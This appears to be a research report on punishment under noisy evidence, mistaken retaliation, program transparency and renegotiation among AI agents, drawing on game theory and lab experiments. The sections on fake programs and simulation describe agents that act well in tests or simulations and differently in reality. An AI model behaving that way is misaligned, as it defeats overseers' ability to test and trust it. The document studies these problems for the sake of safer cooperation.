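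The retailer mustn't learn the results before the review. If it learned that its first dealing had looked fine, it would know that no penalty could follow and could cheat in the other two. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that when partners are patient, releasing information sooner always reduces the scope for cooperation, as does letting them change their actions more often. The speed of software agents, which would otherwise seem to be an advantage, can therefore make cooperation harder.

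Larger batches also need much larger penalties. With five dealings in a batch, the penalty has to be 12,500 times what a cheat would gain, and an honest retailer suffers it once in 100,000 reviews. If the only penalty is an end to cooperation, it can't exceed what future cooperation is worth, so the batches must stay small. Agents with more destructive weapons wouldn't face that limit, and could replace many small losses with a very rare disaster.

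Such a policy would depend on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately. If f is really 0.2 instead of 0.1, honest retailers lose eight times as much as planned with batches of three, and 32 times as much with batches of five. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If one busy season makes all three dealings look bad, an honest retailer might suffer the penalty of 125 in nearly one review out of ten. It would then lose about 12.5 per review, a hundred times the planned loss.

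### Forgiving an apparent betrayal

Noise does more damage when one punishment provokes another. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets nothing. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. This works well if nobody ever errs, but the first error ends cooperation permanently, and both players get about 1 per round from then on. The textbook chapter *Supergames* points out that players who may go to war by accident need a way to recover, which makes grim trigger a poor choice.

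Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move. But if Alice defects by accident, Bob retaliates in the next round, Alice retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error occurs. That error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long enough game, two such players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points per round, however rare the errors are.

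A player can break the cycle by sometimes letting a defection pass, a strategy known as generous tit-for-tat. How often it can do so depends on the payoffs. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates. Defection is therefore unprofitable if the other retaliates more than two thirds of the time, so a player can forgive slightly less than a third of defections. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers follows the same logic, since a player using it also gives in as often as possible without rewarding the other side.

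If each move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, two players who forgive at this rate average about 2.97 points each per round. The pair loses about 3 points per error, 1 in the round where it happens and 2 in the retaliation that follows.

Contrition can also end a cycle of retaliation. A player who knows that it defected by accident accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating, so the quarrel ends after one round. This works for execution errors that the player knows it made, as in Payne's simulated crises, but not for misperception. If Bob wrongly believes that Alice defected, Alice has nothing to be contrite about and sees his retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Generosity works in both cases because it doesn't depend on knowing who made the mistake.

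*Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) studies a relationship in which one player's costs vary and the other player can't observe them. When its costs are high, the first player may have good reason to do something that looks hostile. The second player forgives such acts but counts them, and punishes if there are more than honest behaviour would plausibly produce.

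For instance, a supplier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 might review 100 dealings at a time and punish only if at least 20 looked bad. An honest retailer would average ten bad-looking dealings per review and reach 20 in about one review out of 500. To deter even a single violation, the penalty would have to be roughly 530 times the gain from cheating. The honest retailer's average loss would then be about 0.01 per dealing, compared with 0.125 if the supplier judged each dealing separately. As with smaller batches, the retailer must not see the tally as it grows, and the false alarms must be independent.

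### Fines instead of damage

Forgiveness and patience make mistaken punishments rarer, and using fines instead of suspensions would make them less wasteful. When the supplier suspends an account, the retailer loses sales and the supplier gains nothing. A fine of the same size would deter equally well, and the supplier would receive what the retailer lost, so a mistake would cause no overall loss. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an honest retailer would pay a fine of 1.25 in one dealing out of ten, an average of 0.125 per dealing, which the supplier could return through lower prices.

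Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, gave conditions under which players in repeated dealings can come as close as they like to wasting nothing, if they are patient enough. When the evidence points to one player, they can move to an arrangement that favours the other for a while, instead of having one pay the other in cash. The central condition is that the evidence must distinguish between the players. No violation by one player may produce the same pattern of public outcomes as a violation by another.

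Partnerships often fail this condition. If two partners, Alice and Bob, see only their joint profit, they can't be sure whether a bad year came from one of them shirking or from bad luck. Making Alice pay Bob after every bad year would discourage Alice from shirking but encourage Bob to shirk. They therefore have to punish both partners or neither, and punishing both destroys value. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all. The partners could pay their fines to an outsider, but the outsider would then profit from bad years.

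Fines create a similar temptation. A supplier that collects 1.25 from a retailer after every alarm has a reason to raise more alarms, so the evidence should come from a source the supplier doesn't control. In a larger group, payments between two agents can depend on reports from the others.

A retailer that never gives in to extortion may also refuse to pay a fine. An honest retailer knows that it sent no flood, so if the supplier demands 1.25 and threatens to suspend the account otherwise, the demand looks just like extortion. If the retailer refuses, the supplier suspends the account, and the fine has saved nothing. Both sides could prevent this by lodging deposits with a neutral party, which could then move the money without either side having to give in. But some harms have no equivalent in money, and two states close to war may trust nobody to hold a deposit large enough to matter.

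### Retaliating against the wrong party

With more than two parties, a punisher may detect an offense and still blame the wrong one. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

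Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case to motivate a model with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains y by retaliating against the guilty party but loses 1 − y if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates whenever the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure, and may be wrong almost a quarter of the time even though it reasoned correctly.

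The defender's suspicions depend on the technical evidence and on how everyone is behaving. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less fear of retaliation. Some attackers exploit this by imitating others. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues show that, other things being equal, attackers prefer to imitate whoever is most aggressive. An attacker is also a better target for imitation if its attacks are easy to detect and identify. An agent with a bad reputation can therefore expect to be punished for other agents' attacks.

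Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model. So does detecting more attacks, if the extra attacks are no harder to attribute than the rest. In that case, the detection and false-alarm rates affect the defender's belief about who is guilty only through their ratio, as in the loss formula. The defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it but being too unsure who did it to retaliate, because detecting such an attack only weakens the evidence against others.

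This is why better detection can backfire. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that it is, so it retaliates. Israeli attacks never look Saudi, so Iran can be certain that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi.

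Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure who carried out an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those, and Saudi Arabia begins attacking at every opportunity. Because Saudi attacks are now more common, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to about 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating for those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can. If each has an opportunity a third of the time, the chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent. Mistaken retaliation falls from about 6 per cent of the time to zero, but only because Iran no longer retaliates against anybody.

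Stronger proof of guilt can also backfire, even with a single attacker. In another of their examples, the United States sees signs of a North Korean attack after three quarters of real attacks and one quarter of quiet periods. It then discovers a snippet of code that appears in some North Korean attacks and nowhere else. When it sees the other signs without the snippet, it has more reason to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less readily, so North Korea attacks more often.

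The example assumes that the United States decides whether to retaliate only after seeing the evidence. A government that could bind itself in advance might instead choose the lowest rate of retaliation that deters every attack. The payoffs in the example give these results for the two kinds of defender:

| Defender | Evidence | Chance of attack | Chance of retaliation without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
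| Decides afterwards | No snippet | 25% | 12.5% |
| Decides afterwards | Snippet | 33% | 5.6% |
| Bound in advance | No snippet | 0% | 17% |
| Bound in advance | Snippet | 0% | 8% |

The snippet clearly helps a defender bound in advance, because it halves the rate of mistaken retaliation and North Korea still never attacks. But with or without the snippet, a defender that binds itself hits an innocent country more often than one that doesn't. Since North Korea never attacks, all of the bound defender's retaliation is mistaken, and the defender knows this, like the firms in a price war. AI agents that are better than governments at binding themselves could therefore suffer fewer attacks but carry out more mistaken punishments.

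Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that commits to the best retaliation policy always faces fewer attacks, but that this policy may call for less retaliation after an ambiguous signal than the defender would choose without the commitment. This is because an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm when real attacks are rarer. In a shorter article on American policy, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend hitting back hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

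They also show that a defender always benefits from adding a more destructive weapon to its arsenal, whereas adding a milder one can weaken deterrence by tempting the defender to use it in doubtful cases. This result considers only the defender's payoff, which includes its own loss from retaliating in error but not the harm to the innocent party it hits. Any count of the total value destroyed should include that harm.

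## Models of transparency: what reading and verifying programs can achieve

A supplier that studies its logs learns something about what a retailer did. If it could read the retailer's program, it would also learn what the retailer would do in situations that have not yet come up. Reading programs could make mistakes such as Alice's threat to Bob much rarer, but it does little to limit the damage once a mistake has happened. To limit that damage, agents have to settle in advance what they will do when bargaining fails.

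### Programs that cooperate because they can read each other

The simplest results concern a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, so neither player can punish the other later. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, can avoid mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching programs, so game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium.

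DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. Because it doesn't match code, it also tolerates differences in how programs are written. A defector can't get it to cooperate, because its proof system proves only true statements.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length of the proofs they search is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both DupocBots cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Given a large enough maximum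 length, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that such a proof exists.

The same logic can lead to defection even between programs with a more trusting rule than DupocBot's. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because for them the self-fulfilling statement is that both defect. They miss the gains from cooperation even though each reads the other's program perfectly and predicts its action correctly.

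Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by showing that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. DupocBot punishes a cooperating program because it can't find a short enough proof that the program will cooperate. So an agent with complete access to another agent's code can still punish it by mistake, because it may run out of time or computing power before it works out what the code will do.

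Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which eight simple programs met at random and those that earned more became more common. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a different random mixture, ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside more trusting programs that exploiters could have overrun if those programs had been alone. When the researchers added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent.

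### How much an agent needs to know

In a second set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency. Each program received only a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs its opponent was. The highest probabilities went to programs that resembled the opponent, either in how they behaved towards the others or in how their code was written.

The transparency level, t, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. It is 0 if the information leaves that uncertainty unchanged and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so a t of 0.48 is equivalent to about one and a half questions.

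Each program also has a caution level. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
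| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At a caution of 0.8 and with information about behaviour, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48 full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Raising transparency from 0.1 to 0.4 would therefore make no difference to these agents. Agents that demand certainty before they cooperate need complete transparency.

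Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because no program gains by doing anything else if all the others defect unconditionally.

The thresholds would be different for other sets of programs. They also depend on how Duclaux and colleagues treated an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. The problem affects the outcomes of some pairings, so they had to assume an answer. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate bands of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The agents in these games also have no weapons, so those that know too little lose only the benefit of working together, which may be far smaller than the damage from a threat carried out by mistake.

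### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

In Slantchev's example, countries A and B go to war 30 per cent of the time because A can't tell whether B is strong. If a strong B could prove its strength, A would do best to leave B slightly more than the $2.5 billion that war is worth to B. A weak B could not give the same proof. There would be no wars, and the average loss would fall from $0.9 billion to zero.

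But proving strength can reveal other things. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would attack the weak point if it knew where it was, but won't guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors sent to assess the country's army would also find the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse the inspection, even though refusing leads to war.

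DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a commitment device, such as a program, that examines the other side's device and then determines what its own side does and reveals. The strong country's device would admit inspectors only if the rival's device bound the rival to a peaceful settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. If an agent submits some other device, the other agents share information with one another to punish it and reveal nothing to it.

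They prove that such devices can sustain, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect if the others set out to punish it. This includes outcomes that waste nothing. Devices that reveal information unconditionally can't always do this, as the example of the weak point shows. But they prove only that a wasteless equilibrium exists. Other equilibria exist too, as with the Prisoner's Dilemma programs, and the agents still have to end up in one without waste.

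These devices can deadlock when written as programs, because if each program waits for the other to disclose, neither ever does. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program simulates its counterpart, which may in turn simulate it, and so on. At each level, the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking further, which eventually ends the chain. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain at most the game's largest payoff multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent.

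The program also sometimes has to cut a simulation short to avoid running for ever, and it may then mistakenly punish a counterpart that would have cooperated. The probability of this is low, but the method can't reduce it to zero.

A program's code may also contain secrets the agent wants to keep. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately from the code that governs strategy. Or the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report back only what the devices have agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

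### Fake programs

These results assume that the program an agent displays is the one that decides its actions. Duclaux and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, where each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that if the players choose their programs without randomising, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

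Testing a program instead of reading it leaves a similar gap, because the program can behave well in every test and differently elsewhere. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real situation.

Even a genuine copy of an agent's program doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave, because the agent may have a more powerful version running elsewhere or may replace its program later. A company that hosted both agents could vouch only for what ran on its own servers, and the agents would have to trust the company. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that when developers train neural networks independently, one agent may be unable to recognise a commitment in another's network unless the developers have coordinated beforehand.

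Making an agent easier to verify may also be slow. Clifton points out that an agent that designs a more transparent successor could fall behind rivals that don't, which gives it a reason to stay opaque when competition is fiercest.

Imperfect verification can still prevent most mistakes like Alice's. Suppose that 40 of every 100 targets would pay, but all 100 display the code of an agent that never pays. Alice learns nothing from the code. She makes threats whenever the chance of payment is above one third, so she threatens all 100 and carries out the threat against the 60 who refuse.

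Now suppose an inspection exposes half of the 40 fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 60 genuine refusers (both rates are invented). Only 20 of the 77 targets that pass would pay (26 per cent), so Alice leaves all 77 alone. She threatens the 23 that fail and presses the button on the 3 genuine refusers among them.

The inspection cuts the number of threats carried out by mistake from 60 to 3, although each one still destroys $10,500. But if it exposed fewer than about 29 per cent of the fakes, the chance of payment among those who passed would stay above one third, and Alice would threaten everybody, as before. Here too, a small improvement in transparency may have no effect unless it brings transparency past a threshold.

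### When openness backfires

An agent that can simulate another may discover threats it would not otherwise have made. Suppose Bob follows Yudkowsky's rule and gives in to Alice slightly less than a third of the time, which makes threatening him unprofitable on average. If Alice can run his program in advance, including the step that draws the random number, she knows when he will pay and threatens him only then. She gets $1,000 from every threat and never has to press the button.

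No value is destroyed in this case, but Bob's policy no longer protects him. To restore that protection, he has to either draw the number after Alice has committed, from a source she can't predict, or stop giving in altogether.

Simulations can also mislead the agent that runs them, because a program that can detect it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton's method therefore hides from each program how far down the chain of simulations it is.

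Accurate information can do harm even when nobody misuses it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI adviser that knows more than the parties to a conflict and tries to help one of them. In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The payoffs are:

| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
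|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defender | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 3, attacker 2 |
| Weak defender | Defender −10, attacker 3 | Defender 2, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. The adviser knows whether the defender is strong and can publish proof if it is. When the adviser publishes the proof, the attacker stays away. When the adviser publishes nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender now gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, and each case is equally likely, so its average payoff is −3.5. The average combined payoff of the two sides falls from 3.5 to −1.

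The adviser could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing. Without that commitment it can't stay silent, because publishing the proof helps whenever the defender is strong. An agent that could prove its own strength would face the same pressure.

The attacker in this game makes the major attack knowingly and profits from it, so the attack is not a mistake. Private advice can also hurt the defender. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, the attacker expects the adviser to inform the defender and changes its plans, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. They built both games to show that such losses are possible, so the games don't show how common the losses are.

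Openness also helps an agent that wants to make threats. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that aggressive commitments may become more attractive when the other side can see that they are real. Bob might doubt Alice's threat if she is free to change her mind, but he has no reason to doubt it once he can read a program that forces her to press the button. If she has misjudged him and he refuses, she has to carry it out. Because fewer threats would be bluffs, a larger share of failed threats would end in real damage.

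It also matters whether agents can verify each other's commitments before making their own. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If some time passes before either can verify what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their demands conflict. Faster verification would help, but it would not remove an agent's incentive to avoid looking before it commits.

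### Making a clash less destructive

Since better information can't prevent every clash, agents might also agree on ways to make clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) for people who leave their bargaining to representatives and can't say how likely those representatives are to make any given choice.

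For example, suppose A and a strong B are about to fight over their $10 billion territory, and both know that A has a 65 per cent chance of winning. They could draw lots for the territory at the same odds. A would expect $6.5 billion instead of $4.5 billion, and B would expect $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Neither has to change its demands or agree with the other about what is fair. They would save the $3 billion that the war would have cost, if the loser accepts the result.

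An improvement can make conflict less destructive without making it less frequent. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI. One demands an equal share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They might agree that if bargaining fails, each will try to seize control without using the device.

The difficulty is that there are usually many possible improvements. B might want to draw lots at even odds, and the two would then have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution, in which each agent adds a renegotiation procedure to its usual program. The procedure works as follows:

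1. The program checks whether its counterpart also has the procedure. If not, it bargains as usual.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both bargained as usual.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. All of them must be at least as good for both sides as the wasteful result. The set may depend on how the other program chooses its own.
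4. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes that they share. If they don't overlap, the original result stands.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both employers get nothing. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, so each insists on its own employer's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

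With the procedure, the first assistant can offer to accept any outcome that gives its own employer at least 1 and the second employer exactly 1. This doesn't reward the second assistant for being stubborn, since its employer would also have got 1 if it had given way. The second assistant makes the matching offer. The only outcome both offers allow gives each employer 1, so they meet in slot 3. The two employers now lose 2 points between them from the clash instead of 4.

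The general guarantee has the same form. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, every agent can add the procedure without expecting to lose by it, and if all of them do, each gets at least what it would have received in the efficient outcome it likes least. So in a simple bargain, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

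DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the procedure can't guarantee anything better, even if the agents renegotiate many times. Each agent may expect the other to offer it nearly everything in the last round, and so concede as little as possible until then. If both expect this, they finish barely above the guaranteed minimum.

This minimum is still a great improvement when conflict is very destructive. In the game of Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve while the other goes straight, which gives it −1. If both drivers have committed to going straight, the procedure therefore guarantees each of them at least −1, whereas a crash would give each −100. Together they lose at most 6 points compared with tossing a coin to decide who swerves, whereas in a crash they would lose 204.

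### Conditions for renegotiating

The guarantee depends on the agents knowing each other's payoffs, committing to their programs independently, and being able to read and trust the programs the others submit. Each must also believe that its willingness to renegotiate won't make the others bargain harder. Even then, the proof shows only that adding the procedure is no worse for an agent than leaving it out, so the guarantee also requires indifferent agents to choose the more flexible program.

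In the research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni describes three of these assumptions as unsettled. The first is that agents commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the argument may not need this assumption, but an agent that can broadcast its commitment early may be able to influence what the others choose.

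Another is the belief that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. The argument for it is that an agent can withhold its fallback from any counterpart that bargains harder against agents with the renegotiation procedure. But a counterpart might set its demands by a crude test, such as whether the other agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from agents that do.

DiGiovanni also says that the published procedure needs reworking, because it offers the fallback to any counterpart that has the procedure, even one that renegotiates aggressively, which leaves such a counterpart with little to lose. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though the formal details still need checking, according to the agenda.

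The remaining assumption is that agents can verify what another program would have done in other circumstances. To be sure that Bob isn't demanding more because she will renegotiate, Alice has to know what he would have demanded if she weren't going to renegotiate. This is harder than checking what his program does now. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem, because a counterpart would need to verify only that an agent's goals had changed.

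Clashes can become more frequent when they do less damage. In Chicken without renegotiation, a driver gains by committing to go straight only if they are more than about 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If a clash gives the driver −1, the same as swerving would have, they gain by going straight whenever there is any chance that the other will swerve. Both drivers may then go straight every time and lose 6 points per meeting. If they used to crash in 2 per cent of meetings, they lost only about 4 points per meeting on average from crashes. Renegotiation would have reduced the damage from each clash by 97 per cent but still left them worse off.

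Counterparts that foresee this may refuse to renegotiate with an agent unless its demands stay the same. DiGiovanni's agenda considers two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the procedure. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

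An agent can satisfy participation independence and still become more aggressive. Suppose it would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't renegotiate, but it demands 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most counterparts to renegotiate. It treats all counterparts alike, but it will now clash more often with those that lack the renegotiation procedure, and those clashes will do their full damage because no renegotiation follows.

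## Experiments with people who punish under uncertainty

The models above describe agents that calculate the right penalty and stick to it. Economists have studied how people behave in similar situations, using games with small cash prizes and known error rates. These games don't involve extortion, but they provide evidence about the standing punishments that would remain among agents that refuse extortion, and about whether it helps players to see what their partner intended.

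### Punishing people who may have done nothing wrong

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students play this game in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, players received 20 tokens and either kept them all, earning 20 points, or contributed them all, giving every member 10 points. Each member therefore earned 30 points if all three contributed and 20 if none did.

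In some groups, a contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing on the group's records as a failure to contribute, a form of misperception. Some groups could also punish. Under the regular version, a player who spent one point took 3 from the target, and under the strong version 6. Average earnings per round were:

| Records | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
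| Accurate | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| 10% of contributions misreported | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, groups that could punish earned more, though only strong punishment made a statistically clear difference. When the records contained errors, regular punishment seems to have made groups poorer, and strong punishment left them about as well off as groups that could not punish. The loss from regular punishment was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. Regular punishment raised the contribution rate from 20 to 48 per cent, but the punishments cost more than the extra contributions were worth.

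The published averages imply that about a fifth of regular punishment, and about half of strong punishment, fell on players who had contributed. This assumes that players, who could not tell false records from true ones, treated both alike. The share that fell on contributors was higher under strong punishment partly because 80 per cent of players contributed, which left fewer non-contributors to punish.

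False records explain less than half of the punishment that contributors received. The rest went to players whose records correctly showed a contribution, and some of it came in the first round, when nobody had an earlier offence to avenge. As a result, a player who didn't contribute could expect only about four times as much punishment as one who did, although the records alone would have supported ten times as much. Contributors who were punished were also less likely to contribute in the next round.

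Most of the loss came from how people contributed and punished, not from the false records themselves. Suppose everyone had contributed and had punished only players with bad records, just severely enough to cancel the 10 points that a player gains by keeping the tokens. By the loss formula for repeated dealings, each player would have lost about 1.1 points a round to mistaken punishment and spent at most 0.4 on punishing others. Each would have earned about 28.5 points, far more than players in the real groups earned with either kind of punishment.

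People don't seem to punish less often when the evidence gets worse. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni ran a similar game with 192 people in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player saw a separate report of what every other player had contributed, and the reports were accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time. Players punished on 13 per cent of occasions with perfect reports, 18 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent at 50 per cent accuracy, though each punishment was slightly less severe when reports were less accurate. The researchers had expected less punishment when reports were less reliable.

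Players in this game would each earn 30 units a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everyone contributed everything. When reports were always accurate and punishment was allowed, players averaged 36.7. At 50 per cent accuracy, they averaged 31.2 with punishment and 35.3 without it, so they would have done better if nobody had punished. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, groups with punishment earned only about as much as groups without it.

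For each point of punishment received, players who had given less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while those who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5 units.

Later experiments changed who decides on punishment. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (2015), Ambrus and Greiner let groups punish by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than with individual punishment, even when records were unreliable, mainly because voting curbed the punishment of contributors. Giving the power to one person appears to work less well. The title of a 2016 paper by Fischer and colleagues states the result: *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation*.

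### Waiting for a second offence

People were more patient in a game where they could retaliate only by withdrawing cooperation. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. After every round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. As in Payne's simulated crises, players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

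When cooperation was worth 8 points to the partner, 66 per cent of players in games with errors kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, compared with 42 per cent in games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was an accident. The researchers estimated which strategies people were using and what each would earn on average against that mix of opponents. The table shows six of the strategies in this treatment.

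| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats: defect only after two defections in a row | 20% | 29.7 |
| Lenient grim trigger: defect forever after three bad rounds in a row | 11% | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat: copy the partner's last move | 7% | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 28.1 |
| Grim trigger: defect forever after one defection | 4% | 24.0 |
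| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

Tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy that people used, but it beat ordinary tit-for-tat by only about 2 per cent. People lost more by ending cooperation permanently after a single defection, or by never cooperating. Tit-for-two-tats resembles the batches described earlier. A partner who always means to cooperate appears to defect in one round out of eight, but the chance of this happening in both of two given consecutive rounds is only 1 in 64.

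Patience was profitable only when there was enough to gain from cooperating. When cooperation was worth 3 points to the partner, always defecting was both the most common strategy and the most profitable, and players cooperated in only 32 per cent of rounds. Cooperation also varied with the error rate. When cooperation was worth 8 points, people cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds without errors, 82 per cent when one move in 16 went wrong, and 59 per cent when one in eight did.

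This experiment has been successfully replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 studies and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* among the successes. Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replication project.

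### Seeing what the other player intended

If people are patient because they can't tell accidents from betrayals, showing them the difference should help. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by running the same game with one change, in which the computer showed players both their partner's actual move and the move the partner had chosen. The error rate was again 1/8. The researchers compared 84 people who saw intentions with 162 from the earlier experiment who did not, and with 92 who played without errors. The shares of rounds in which players cooperated were:

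| Value of cooperation to the partner | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

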